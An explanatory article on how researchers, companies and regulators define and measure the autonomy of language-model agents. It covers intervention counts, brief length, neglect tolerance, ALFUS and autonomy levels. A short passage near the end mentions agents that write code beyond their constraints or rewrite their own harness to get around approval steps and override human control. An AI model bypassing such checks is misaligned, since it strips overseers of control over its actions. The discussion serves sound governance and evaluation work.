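# Defining and measuring the autonomy of language-model agents

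## What agent autonomy is and why it is hard to measure

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on a computer as well as write text. Its autonomy is, roughly, how much of a job it does without a person directing it. Researchers score agents on autonomy, governance frameworks sort agents into levels by it, and the EU AI Act mentions it in its definition of an AI system, but these uses do not all refer to the same property. Some mean that an agent needs no help while it works, and others mean that it can start from a one-line instruction. An agent can easily have one of these properties without the other.

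### How an agent works

In an agent, a language model works on a task in a loop, rather than just answering a question as a chatbot does. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides this loop into three steps. The model plans how to make progress on the task, acts through one of its tools, and observes the result, which it then uses to plan again.

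Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and files the claim in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly limit, the agent doesn't know what the limit is, so it may pause to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive, and then try again. It continues in this loop until the work is done or it needs something from a person.

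The model produces only text. The harness, the software around the model, turns that text into actions and feeds the results back. It also supplies the tools (a browser, a mail account, a program that runs code) and enforces the permissions. The same model can therefore be used in two different agents, one that sends email freely and one that waits for a person to approve each message.

Before the run, someone writes the brief, the initial prompt that gives the agent its task. Any human input after that is an intervention: an answer to a question, an approval, a correction, an interruption, or a takeover in which the person finishes the task themselves.

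To compare agents, researchers use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, on which different agents run under the same conditions. Office tasks have many parts, and a plain pass or fail hides where a run went wrong, so benchmark designers often divide a task into checkpoints, parts that a grader can verify separately: the file exists in the right folder, the total is correct, the message reached the right person. (Reid and colleagues write of "approval checkpoints", where the harness holds the agent until a person consents. Those are interventions and have nothing to do with grading.)

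### A definition in two halves

The word "agent" has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents*, and "autonomy" has several competing ones. Milsom (2025) gives a useful starting definition in *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, a master's dissertation that compares brief and detailed prompts on twelve finance tasks. Milsom defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's loop can carry a task from intent to completion with "minimal intervention, or brevity of initial prompt". The definition ends with an unfinished parenthesis, "forcing agents to have more", where the missing word is presumably something like "freedom".

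How little a person intervenes during an agent's run is separate from how brief their instructions were beforehand. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority makes a similar distinction in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses organisations that deploy agents. Under the framework, an agent's autonomy depends mainly on its instructions and on the level of human involvement. An agent told to use its own judgement has many decisions to make at each stage, while one that follows a detailed operating procedure has few. With either kind of instructions, a person may approve every action, approve only the critical ones, or only review the log afterwards.

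The amount of detail in an agent's instructions can vary independently of how often a person corrects it while it works. For example, an office manager might want an agent to tell the heads of department which supplier contracts are about to run out. A short brief would make that request in one line. A page-long brief would also name the folder where the contracts are, set the cut-off at three months, exclude contracts that renew automatically, list the four columns of the spreadsheet and give the wording of the message to each head. With either brief, the manager might leave the agent alone or correct it ten times along the way.

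| Brief | Corrections during the run | Autonomous by minimal intervention? | Autonomous by brevity of the brief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | None | Yes | Yes |
| One line | Ten | No | Yes |
| One page | None | Yes | No |
| One page | Ten | No | No |

Read literally, Milsom's definition counts three of these four runs as autonomous, since either property is enough. If "or" were replaced with "and", only the run with a one-line brief and no corrections would qualify. Neither version ranks the two mixed runs against each other, and there is no obvious way to decide how many extra corrections a shorter brief should offset.

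The mixed runs may be more alike than they look. If the ten corrections state the same rules as the long brief (leave out the automatic renewals, put the end date in its own column), the manager has given the same direction in both runs, only at different times. Yet the run with the long brief looks more autonomous if we count interventions and less autonomous if we count words in the brief. Timing does affect how much attention the agent needs, since a manager who makes corrections has to watch for each mistake, while one who writes the rules in advance does not. But the attention an agent needs is separate from how much it worked out for itself.

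Human effort can also shift from during a run to before it. *MatHarness* (2026), a paper on an agent system for computational materials science, splits human intervention H into two terms, H = H_cap + H_run. H_cap is one-time help that people turn into reusable skills and safeguards, and H_run is the help that each new run still needs. For example, once someone has corrected how the agent assigns calculations to hardware and saved the correction as a standing instruction, nobody has to repeat it, and the effort it took, averaged over all runs, approaches zero as the number of runs grows. *MatHarness* treats H_run as the proper measure of continuous autonomy. That seems right for measuring how much supervision an agent needs, but it overstates how much the agent decides for itself, because the earlier human decisions still shape each run and are not counted as interventions.

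### Capability, latitude and permission

Capability is how well an agent performs tasks under stated conditions. Lassiter and Bent distinguish it from autonomy, following the argument in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that designers can set autonomy independently of capability. A strong model that must wait for human approval before every action is capable but barely autonomous, while a weak agent that never stops to ask has a lot of autonomy even if it gets the task wrong. By contrast, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) makes autonomy a kind of capability, defining it as the most complex class of tasks that an agent can complete end to end, with acceptable reliability and no human assistance. Milsom's wording leans the same way, since it concerns how far the loop *can* take a task.

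An agent's reach is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, which IMDA calls its action-space. Reach is separate from how much the agent decides for itself. An agent that can only read a contracts folder may still choose its own method from start to finish, and an agent that can pay invoices may follow a script line by line.

The brief raises a subtler difficulty, because a longer brief usually both reduces the agent's latitude and gives it more information. Latitude means the decisions about what to do and how to do it that a person leaves to the agent. "Use these four columns" takes away one of those decisions, while "The contracts are in the Legal folder" supplies a fact the agent would otherwise have to find, without taking away any decision that matters. Milsom's detailed prompts name data sources as well as fixing methods and formats. Comparing short briefs with long ones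 therefore varies both what the agent knows and how free it is.

A brief is underspecified when it leaves out information that affects what counts as a correct result. *LHAW* (2026) sorts these gaps into four kinds: goal, constraint, input and context. In the contracts task, the manager might fail to mention that the heads need a spreadsheet (goal), that automatic renewals do not count (constraint), where the files are (input) or that two departments merged last month (context).

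Anthropic distinguishes gaps that an agent can close by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. The agent in the expenses example can look up the hotel limit, because the policy is on the shared drive. It can't find out on its own that the manager wants the catering contract left out because of a phone call that morning. An agent that stops to ask about the contract has behaved sensibly, but its question still counts as an intervention.

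An agent's granted autonomy, which is what it may do without a human, can also differ from its exercised autonomy, which is what it actually does without one in a given run. Anthropic's users can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent might be free to read a calendar but need approval to send an invitation. These settings determine its granted autonomy, but an agent with every permission switched on may still pause six times to check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) accordingly treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, the user's oversight and the product's design, rather than as a fixed property of a model.

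A count of human interventions can also understate an agent's autonomy, because it includes approvals given by reflex, when the agent is in practice working more or less alone. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a scale of autonomy tiers, including one where a person approves every material action. If the approval log shows that the reviewer accepts everything by reflex, they place the deployment one tier higher, whatever the software's settings. To detect reflexive approval, they suggest checking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and planting harmless but wrong proposals to see who catches them.

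### The confounding problem

A confound is a factor that changes along with the one researchers are studying, so they can mistake its effect for the effect of the factor they are studying. For example, if a school gives extra lessons to struggling pupils, those pupils may still get lower marks than the others because they already found the work hard. An observer could wrongly conclude that the lessons lowered their marks.

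Task difficulty is the factor that makes agent autonomy hard to measure. A task's difficulty is how likely a given solver is to fail it under fixed conditions. Researchers often approximate this by how long a skilled person needs to complete the task.

Shortening an agent's brief to give it more autonomy can also make the task harder. Suppose an experimenter cuts the brief for the contracts task from a page to one line, and the agent fails more often. The agent now has to search for the folder, guess the cut-off date and work out which four columns the grader checks. If it lists the contracts that end within two months and the grader requires three, it fails because it guessed wrong, and a competent temp on their first day could have made the same mistake. The success rate therefore doesn't show whether the agent handles autonomy badly or lacked information it needed.

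Counts of human help are also hard to interpret, because agents tend to need more help on harder tasks, where they get stuck more often and a person has more to correct. An agent that needs two corrections on an easy task and ten on a hard one has not become less autonomous. Anthropic raises this caveat about its own usage data, noting that if experienced users interrupt an agent more, they may be giving it harder work. But a long, difficult task may also get less supervision per action than a trivial one, because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

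Turning the count into a rate does not solve this. Lassiter and Bent list two forms of the human intervention rate, one averaged over tasks and one that divides the number of interventions by the number of steps. An agent corrected ten times in 40 steps has a rate of 0.25 per step. If it takes another 160 needless steps without further correction, the rate falls to 0.05 and the agent looks five times as independent. Running time is also unreliable, because a more capable model finishes the same work sooner while more ambitious tasks take longer, and an observer sees only the net result.

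Success and help also affect each other. A person who steps in ten times may rescue a run that would have failed, which raises the success rate but reduces the agent's own share of the work. Neither the success rate nor the amount of help measures autonomy by itself. Even together, they don't control for task difficulty unless the study runs the same task under two or more conditions and keeps the necessary information the same in each.

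### Who needs the measure

A firm that buys an agent wants to know how much staff time it will take up and what it will do unsupervised. A vendor's report that the agent ran without help in trials means little unless the buyer knows how hard the tasks were and how much work went into the task instructions. Hsu and colleagues find no published standard in financial services for stating, in a form an outsider could test, what a deployed agent may do and how autonomously. Customers, boards and examiners depend on the deploying institution's own description.

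Safety evaluators worry about autonomy largely because it affects people's chances to step in. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that agent failures pose distinctive risks because humans have fewer opportunities to intervene. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI that proposes scoring agents from their code, calls assessing autonomy crucial to understanding both benefits and risks. Confounding can lead an evaluator to dangerously underestimate an agent's autonomy. An agent that fails because of a vague prompt may look unable to work alone, even though a page of instructions would have let it run unattended.

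Annex XIII of the EU AI Act includes a model's "level of autonomy" among the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, in the same item as benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities. This wording treats autonomy as a capability of the model. If autonomy depends as much on the instructions, the harness and the user's habits as on the model, a regulator cannot measure it by examining the model alone.

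## Competing definitions of autonomy

Roboticists had to define autonomy long before language models could use tools, because operators needed to know how long they could safely stop watching a robot. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* gives the definition that came to dominate the field: the degree to which a robot operates without continuous supervision or intervention from a human operator. This is close to the minimal-intervention half of Milsom's definition but leaves out the brief. The paper calls it narrow compared with accounts of human autonomy outside robotics, where the word's Greek roots, "self" and "law", suggest governing oneself and not just working without supervision.

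### Neglect tolerance and fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by how long a person can ignore it. They chose this measure because they want robots to serve people by letting them do more with the same amount of attention. They call the goal of building a robot that never needs people "ultimately marginal".

Their example is a robot that takes a compass heading, drives until it meets a tree or a rock, and then stops and waits. Its effectiveness at any moment is its speed towards a target. The longer the operator looks away, the more likely it is that the robot has run into something, so its average effectiveness falls with time. Neglect tolerance describes this decline. To measure it, an experimenter sets a minimum acceptable effectiveness and times how long the robot takes to fall below it. This neglect time is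 NT in the formulas.

Interaction effort, IE, is what it costs the operator to get the robot going again, in the simplest case a number of minutes. It covers choosing which robot to attend to, grasping its situation, planning its next move and expressing that plan through the controls. Three further measures follow from NT and IE:

- Robot attention demand, the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up: RAD = IE / (IE + NT)
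- Free time, the share left over: FT = 1 − RAD
- Fan-out, the number of such robots that one person can run at once: FO = 1 / RAD = (IE + NT) / IE

Suppose the robot drives for 8 minutes before it needs help (neglect time, NT), and the operator takes 2 minutes to give it a new heading (interaction effort, IE). Robot attention demand (RAD) is then 2 / (2 + 8) = 0.2, so the operator has 80% of their time free and can run five such robots in total. Interaction effort is mostly thinking, which cannot be timed directly, but an experimenter can calculate it by adding robots until another one stops helping. If that happens at five robots (fan-out, FO), IE = NT / (FO − 1) = 8 / 4 = 2 minutes.

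The next table varies the example. The numbers are invented, but Olsen and Goodrich discuss every one of these changes.

| Situation | NT (minutes) | IE (minutes) | RAD | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic robot | 8 | 2 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Same robot at half speed | 16 | 2 | 0.11 | 9 |
| Robot that takes instructions in formal logic | 40 | 20 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Basic robot among denser obstacles | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 2 |

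Halving the robot's speed nearly doubles its fan-out, even though the robot makes no new decisions. On a journey of five legs, the operator still spends ten minutes giving five instructions, but the journey takes 90 minutes instead of 50.

The robot that takes instructions in formal logic runs without help five times as long as the basic one, but it takes up more of the operator's time because the instructions are so laborious to write. Similarly, an agent might work alone all afternoon from a brief that took all morning to write. If a robot runs unattended only because its designers keep reprogramming it, Olsen and Goodrich count the reprogramming as interaction too. *MatHarness* would classify that work as one-time help and exclude it from its measure of continuous autonomy.

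Denser obstacles make the task more difficult, so the same robot stops sooner and the operator has to think harder about where to send it next. A bigger field with the same obstacle density would not change the neglect curve. A neglect time therefore means little without a description of the field, and two robots can be compared only on the same field.

Neglect tolerance can be measured with or without a user. Without one, an experimenter places the robot at random, gives it a random goal and times how long it keeps making progress. The result depends on the robot and the terrain. Olsen and Goodrich found, however, that real users often step in earlier, for instance when they see the robot heading into a dead end that it has not yet detected. Timing the gap between a user's instructions captures this, but the result then depends on the user too. People who distrust a robot interrupt it sooner,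 which lowers its measured neglect tolerance even though the robot is the same.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), rewrote the equation in terms of a robot's activity time and interaction time, and described how to measure activity directly. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010), objected that fan-out assumes ideal conditions, in which an operator moves from robot to robot in sequence and never answers a false alarm. Five is therefore better read as an upper limit than as a guide to staffing.

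The same calculation works for a language-model agent if the operator's minutes include the time spent writing the brief. In the contracts task, suppose the page-long brief takes 20 minutes to write and needs no corrections, while the one-line brief takes one minute and needs ten corrections of two minutes each. If the agent works alone for 80 minutes in both runs, its attention demand is 20/100 = 0.20 with the long brief and 21/101, or about 0.21, with the short one. Measuring briefs and corrections in minutes makes them comparable, which Milsom's definition does not. But the measure covers only the manager's time, so the result is the same whether the manager or the agent decided to leave out the automatic renewals.

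### ALFUS and its three axes

Measures based on human attention also give high scores to simple machines that do easy jobs. A washing machine needs no attention during a wash cycle, but few people would call it highly autonomous. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) use this example in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* to explain why they score more than human interaction. Their framework came out of workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sponsored for government laboratories, contractors and users of unmanned vehicles. The group first called its central idea "levels of autonomy" and later renamed it "contextual autonomous capability", which has three axes: human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity.

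Mission complexity rises with the number of subtasks, the coordination needed with other machines, the on-the-spot planning and the knowledge required. Huang and colleagues propose measuring environmental complexity with a "solution ratio", the number of moves open to the robot divided by the number that would serve its mission. In a flat, empty field every move works, so the ratio is 1. At a junction with eight ways out, two of them useful, it is 4, and where no move works it is infinite. They acknowledge that a wide bridge and a narrow one can both score 1, so they suggest also rating how hard the correct move is to carry out.

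To score a system, analysts break its mission into subtasks, rate each of the smallest subtasks on every metric, and average those ratings to score the levels above. In one worked example, a subtask gets a 6 with weight 1 and an 8 with weight 1.2, and the composite is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. A standard weighted average, which divides by the sum of the weights, would give about 7.1. The report does not specify what the weights should add up to, so two programmes could give the same machine different scores.

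The group is wary of collapsing the three axes into one number because very different systems can get the same total. In its example, a system that scores 2 for mission, 5 for environment and 8 for independence totals 15, and so does one that scores 7, 2 and 6. The first does something simple almost alone, while the second does something complicated in an easy setting with more help. The group also asked whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a fully autonomous vehicle. The two might well tie at the top for human independence, but they differ in what they do and where they do it.

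The human-independence axis is the most useful part of ALFUS for language-model agents because it has a separate metric for each half of Milsom's definition. One is the ratio of human intervention time to mission time. The other is the share of the mission plan that people write beforehand, which corresponds to the detail in a brief. A further metric grades the level at which a person gives instructions, from assigning a whole mission, through setting strategic goals, tactical goals, tasks and a route, down to controlling individual motors.

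That last scale is a better guide to latitude than brevity is, because latitude depends on how abstract an instruction is, and length is only a rough guide to that. "Turn left" is very short but leaves nothing to decide, while ten pages on what a board hopes to get out of a merger may leave nearly everything open.

A robot can also score higher on ALFUS by asking good questions. On the communication metric, a robot that identifies the right person and negotiates with them scores higher than one that relies on humans to decide what to communicate. Simply counting interventions, by contrast, makes an agent look less independent each time it asks a question.

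Keeping difficulty on its own axes should stop people from thinking a machine is highly independent when its job is just easy. However, Huang and colleagues admit that the axes overlap. The workshops never settled whether a mission's complexity depends on who performs it. Some members held that the requirements are the same for a person and a machine, while others held that the two would break the work into different parts. Recording a task's difficulty also doesn't hold it constant, so when two systems have different scores on all three axes, an observer still has to guess how one would do the other's job.

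### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "autonomy" in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, as when the French call someone who can live independently *autonome*. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region. Either can exist without the other, since a self-governing region may be governed badly and a competent adult may be in prison.

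Machines show the same mismatches. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more alone than NASA let them do, because failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers micromanaged them. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The reverse error is over-trust, giving a machine more freedom than it can handle. A machine with little capability and little freedom is a burden to its operators, and one with a lot of both can still cause trouble if the people around it cannot tell what it is doing or why.

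Few interventions and a short brief don't correspond well to Milsom's self-sufficiency and self-directedness, respectively.

Counting human interventions does not distinguish an agent's lack of self-sufficiency from limits on its freedom. If an agent gets stuck on a broken spreadsheet formula and a person repairs it, the person is making up for a lack of self-sufficiency. If the agent proposes a correct payment and a person has to approve it, the agent was competent and the person restricted its freedom. Both events count as one intervention. A count of zero does not establish self-sufficiency, because it might only mean that nobody was watching.

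Short briefs also mix self-directedness with self-sufficiency. The brief "Tell the heads which contracts are running out" lets the agent choose a cut-off date, which is self-directedness, and requires it to find the contracts folder, which takes self-sufficiency. Even with a one-line brief, an agent has little freedom if its harness blocks most of the actions it might choose.

Milsom's two criteria classify human input by when it arrives, while Bradshaw and colleagues' distinction classifies it by whether it makes up for something the agent cannot do or decides something the agent could have decided. A log of a run records the timing automatically, but identifying the purpose usually requires judging whether the agent would have managed without the input.

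Two of the leading AI companies emphasize different sides of this divide in the definitions of agents that Lassiter and Bent quote. OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", is mainly about self-sufficiency. Anthropic's is mainly about self-directedness, since it describes language models that direct their own processes and keep control over how they accomplish a task.

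### Definitions for AI agents

Researchers who write about language-model agents disagree more about what autonomy is a property of than about what it feels like to a user. They variously attribute it to the agent's design, its performance, the way people state its goals, or the whole arrangement of agent, user and product.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement. The paper illustrates this with an agent asked to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and computer stay the same, and only the user's role changes, from an operator who does the planning to an observer. In one version, the user picks the sources and the agent summarises them on demand. In another, the two divide the work. In a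 third, the agent draws up the plan and consults the user about which literature to pursue.

One definition of autonomy separates it from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but if it runs in the background all day without supervision, it has a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Under this definition, a washing machine would be autonomous but have very little agency.

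Under their definition, a "user" is whoever issues the initial request, and that can be another AI system. An agent that consults a supervising agent before every action therefore has low autonomy, even if no human has checked either agent for a week. This definition suits engineers who build systems from several agents, but people concerned about human oversight need a different measure.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit et al., 2023) puts more weight on results. It defines "agenticness" as the degree to which a system can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision. It divides this into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. Independent execution is the closest of these to autonomy, and means how reliably the system achieves its goals with little human intervention. Three of the four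 components closely resemble the ALFUS axes. But ALFUS scores human independence largely by what people do, such as the share of the mission they spend intervening, whereas independent execution also requires success, so an agent that fails without supervision has not executed independently in this sense.

The short-brief criterion derives from *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, in which Chan and colleagues (2023) name four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. They define underspecification as the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how to do it. For example, telling an agent to raise a shop's sales without saying how relies on more agency than dictating each price change.

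Underspecification in Chan and colleagues' sense means leaving out the method, whereas *LHAW* studies missing information. If the contracts brief stated the goal completely, down to the four columns, but left the method entirely to the agent, the agent would have the information it needed and would exercise agency in Chan and colleagues' sense. An agent given a brief that prescribed every click but omitted the cut-off date would not exercise agency in that sense, and it would lack information it needed to succeed.

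A short brief usually omits some of the method and some facts that only the user knows, which is how success from a one-line brief came to sound like a measure of autonomy. Such success is decent evidence of autonomy if the missing part was the method, but it was partly luck if the agent needed a fact that only the user knew.

Anthropic treats autonomy as an emergent characteristic of a deployment and declines to give a precise formal definition. It describes an agent with minimal autonomy as doing exactly what a person explicitly requests, and one with high autonomy as deciding what to do and how, with little or no human involvement. Like Milsom, Anthropic combines latitude with a lack of oversight, which makes it just as hard to rank agents that have a lot of latitude but are closely overseen, or the reverse. When its coding agent stops to ask a question, Anthropic describes the agent as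 limiting its autonomy, but adds in a footnote that stopping to ask is in a sense itself a form of agency.

On this view, the same model can have a different level of autonomy for each customer. This may be accurate, though it is awkward for regulators.

### The wording in law and policy

Legislators have mostly wanted to settle which systems fall under a rule, which requires a threshold more than a scale. Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in full in Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), covers a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat autonomy as the second element of this definition and take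 its meaning from Recital 12 of the Act, which mentions both "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and capabilities to operate without human intervention.

That recital contains both sides of the academic dispute. Independence from involvement depends on how people set a system up, while the capability to operate without intervention depends on what the system can do. The distinction hardly matters for a threshold of "some degree", which almost any language-model agent meets. It becomes a problem when someone uses the same words to rank systems, as regulators may do under Annex XIII of the Act.

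The OECD, whose definition of an AI system underlies much of this legislation, published a report on agents in February 2026. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD's summary of the report, describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment "with a degree of autonomy", use tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapt to changing inputs and contexts. In the summary, "agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that break down tasks and pursue complex objectives over extended periods, in less predictable settings and with minimal human supervision. The definition of an agent thus uses autonomy without explaining it, and the definition of agentic AI combines the ALFUS axes under a single label. Five coordinated agents that stop for approval every minute would meet most of the second definition but not the requirement of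 minimal human supervision. A better approach, which the summary suggests for future work, is to use typologies that list level of autonomy separately from adaptiveness, domain of operation and scale of impact.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) compares eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks with the architectures of six leading developers. It argues that legal definitions consistently conflate a model's capability with the architecture that turns the model into an agent. The criticism fits Recital 12 well, but it is a little harsh on the drafters because researchers had not agreed on the distinction either.

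### The definitions applied to two agents

Suppose a firm gives the contracts task to two agents, one weak and one strong, with the same one-line brief. The weak agent has every permission and runs overnight unsupervised. It misreads the end dates and sends each head of department a wrong list. The strong agent works out every step itself and would get the lists right, but its harness holds each action until the manager approves it.

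| Definition of autonomy | Weak agent, unattended | Strong agent, asks before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect tolerance | Low | Low |
| Human independence (ALFUS) | High | Middling or low |
| Self-sufficiency | Low | High |
| Self-directedness | High | Low |
| Design without user involvement | High | Low |
| Reliable achievement with little supervision | Low | Low as deployed, probably high without the approvals |
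| Achieving a goal without a specified method | Low | High |
| Characteristic of the deployment | High | Low |
| EU AI Act threshold | Met | Met |
| OECD definition of an agent | Met | Met |

Neglect tolerance is the most surprising row, because both agents have short neglect times. The weak agent keeps going all night, but its effectiveness drops below any reasonable minimum as soon as it misreads the first date. The strong agent stops after one step and waits. Both results are fair from the manager's point of view, since the strong agent needs attention all evening and the weak agent will need it in the morning, when the heads start to complain.

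The definitions of Feng and colleagues and of Chan and colleagues rank the two agents in opposite orders. Feng and colleagues treat approval before every action as a sign of low autonomy, which places the strong agent lower. The strong agent ranks higher on Chan and colleagues' criterion of underspecification, because it turned a one-line instruction into a correct method and the approvals supplied none of that method. If the manager had rewritten the strong agent's steps instead of approving them, the agent would lose this advantage.

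Shavit and colleagues' wording gives two answers for the strong agent, depending on how strictly one reads "can". With the approvals in place, the agent achieves nothing under limited supervision. It presumably could without them, but a tester would have to remove them and run the task again to find out. The legal definitions do not distinguish between the agents, which is not a flaw in a test of whether the law applies. However, a buyer cannot tell from the phrase "autonomous within the meaning of the Act" how much help an agent needs.

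### Separating autonomy from capability

Most of the disagreement in that table is about whether an agent has to be good at its task to count as autonomous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes the clearest case that it does not. The paper accepts that capability may influence autonomy, but its five versions of one agent show that a developer can still vary autonomy by design. Separating the two also lets developers make an agent less autonomous without using a worse model.

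If the definition of autonomy includes success, researchers can't test whether agents fail more often when people leave them alone, because every agent that counts as autonomous succeeds by definition. Anthropic also offers weak evidence for keeping the two separate. The longest stretches of unassisted work by its coding agent lengthened smoothly across model releases, whereas a pure effect of capability should have produced jumps. The evidence is weak because the users and their tasks were changing over the same months.

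If autonomy means independence from human supervision, a washing machine is highly autonomous. This objection is obvious but not very damaging, because a measure can account for the difficulty of the job separately. ALFUS reports difficulty alongside the independence score, so a washing machine can receive a high independence score for a simple job.

The weak agent makes it harder to separate autonomy from capability. It finished without human involvement, but the manager will spend the morning reading complaints, checking dates and sending corrections, and may redo the whole task. A measure that counts human involvement only until the agent stops gives the agent a higher score for failing to detect that it needed help. A buyer should count the repairs too, but the amount of repair depends on how well the agent did the work, so the measure would then partly reflect capability.

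The version of Feng and colleagues' agent that consults its user asks for help during a run when it meets an obstacle it can't get past, such as a login that only the user has. Some obstacles would stop any agent, but others would stop only a weak one, so two agents with the same design can ask for help at very different rates. How often the user becomes involved therefore depends in good part on the agent's ability, even though the design determines when the user may become involved.

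The argument supports separating granted autonomy from capability, but not separating exercised autonomy from capability. A speed limit and a car's top speed can each change without affecting the other, but the car's actual speed depends on both, and on the driver. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as something like the speed limit, Anthropic as something like the actual speed, and Shavit and colleagues as something closer to the top speed. All three are worth knowing, and much of the disagreement over whether autonomy is separable from capability comes from using one word for them.

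A developer's limits on an agent's autonomy may not hold if the agent can get around them. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) identifies systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints as the most advanced form of full autonomy, and argues that complete freedom to do so creates the potential to override human control. The agents in the contracts example can safely be assumed unable to bypass an approval step, so a developer can set their autonomy wherever the firm likes. A developer can also require approval before every action for an agent skilled enough to rewrite its own harness, but whether that requirement holds depends partly on the agent's capability.

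## Autonomy levels read from an agent's design

An evaluator can judge how much autonomy an agent has by reading its design, without running it. The evidence includes the product's documentation, the controls that the user sees, the permissions in the harness and, where the developer publishes it, the source code. The evaluator uses this evidence to work out whether the agent has to wait for approval, what its tools can change and who can stop it, and then assigns a level, usually a number up to 5. Lassiter and Bent note that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks instead. Reading a design takes fewer resources and avoids the risk that the agent does damage during a test.

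### One request at five levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* has the most detailed scheme for rating products by their controls. Feng and colleagues name each of the five levels after the role the user still has: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They describe how the same agent handles their request about the economic impact of generative AI at each level. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents on a computer it shares with the user.

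At level 1, the user is an operator. They decide to begin with a web search, for example, and the agent suggests queries. When they open a report, they can ask for a summary, and when they start plotting data in a code editor, the agent offers to complete their lines of code. The agent acts only when the user calls on it or accepts a suggestion, and it leaves judgements, such as which data source is more reliable, to the user.

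At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it directly, assigning the reading to the agent and keeping the data analysis. When the agent hits a paywall, it reports the problem, and the user tells it to skip the article. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can immediately take over its work.

At level 3 the user becomes a consultant and may lose the power to take over. If they want to see the research questions before data analysis begins, they have to ask and wait for the agent to revise its plan. The agent asks them which parts of the literature to examine more closely and checks its references with them.

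The level 4 agent displays its plan but doesn't ask for comments. The user is now an approver and can list, before the run, the actions that need their consent, such as logging in to a website. The agent then chooses its own datasets, ignores articles it can't open, and contacts the user only when it needs a password or a signature on something important. Near the end, it proposes a casual report in bullet points and waits for the user to accept or reject the proposal. A level 3 agent might have asked what the user wanted from the report.

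At level 5, the user is an observer who sends the request and receives a finished report with charts. The agent works around every obstacle by itself. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise influence the run.

A rater can use these sketches to check an agent for the controls each level requires: a way to hand work back and forth at level 2, a channel for detailed feedback at level 3, and approval prompts at level 4. But users don't always take the role that the controls make possible. Someone who gives a level 2 agent the whole plan and never looks at the shared document is, in practice, an observer.

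Feng and colleagues want outside bodies to issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it involves its user, and the certifier would test it. The developer would have to renew the certificate after any change to the agent's tools or environment. Feng and colleagues also warn against treating the levels as a scale of risk. If a level 5 agent can earn money alone and a level 4 agent can do the same after one click of approval, the two are about equally risky.

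### Scales based on tasks, capability and handover

Several other schemes use nearly the same numbers for different things. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels of driving automation, which run from an ordinary car to one that never needs a driver. A system's level rises with the range of tasks it performs independently: one task at A.1, several at A.2, most at A.3, all in certain circumstances at A.4, and all without oversight at A.5.

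This works better for cars than for office agents. Every driver has to steer, brake and watch the road, so engineers can list the tasks and mark which ones are automated. There is no such list for the contracts task. Reading the end dates and writing to the heads of department might count as two tasks or as twenty, so two raters could put the same agent at A.2 and A.3 even if they agree on everything it does.

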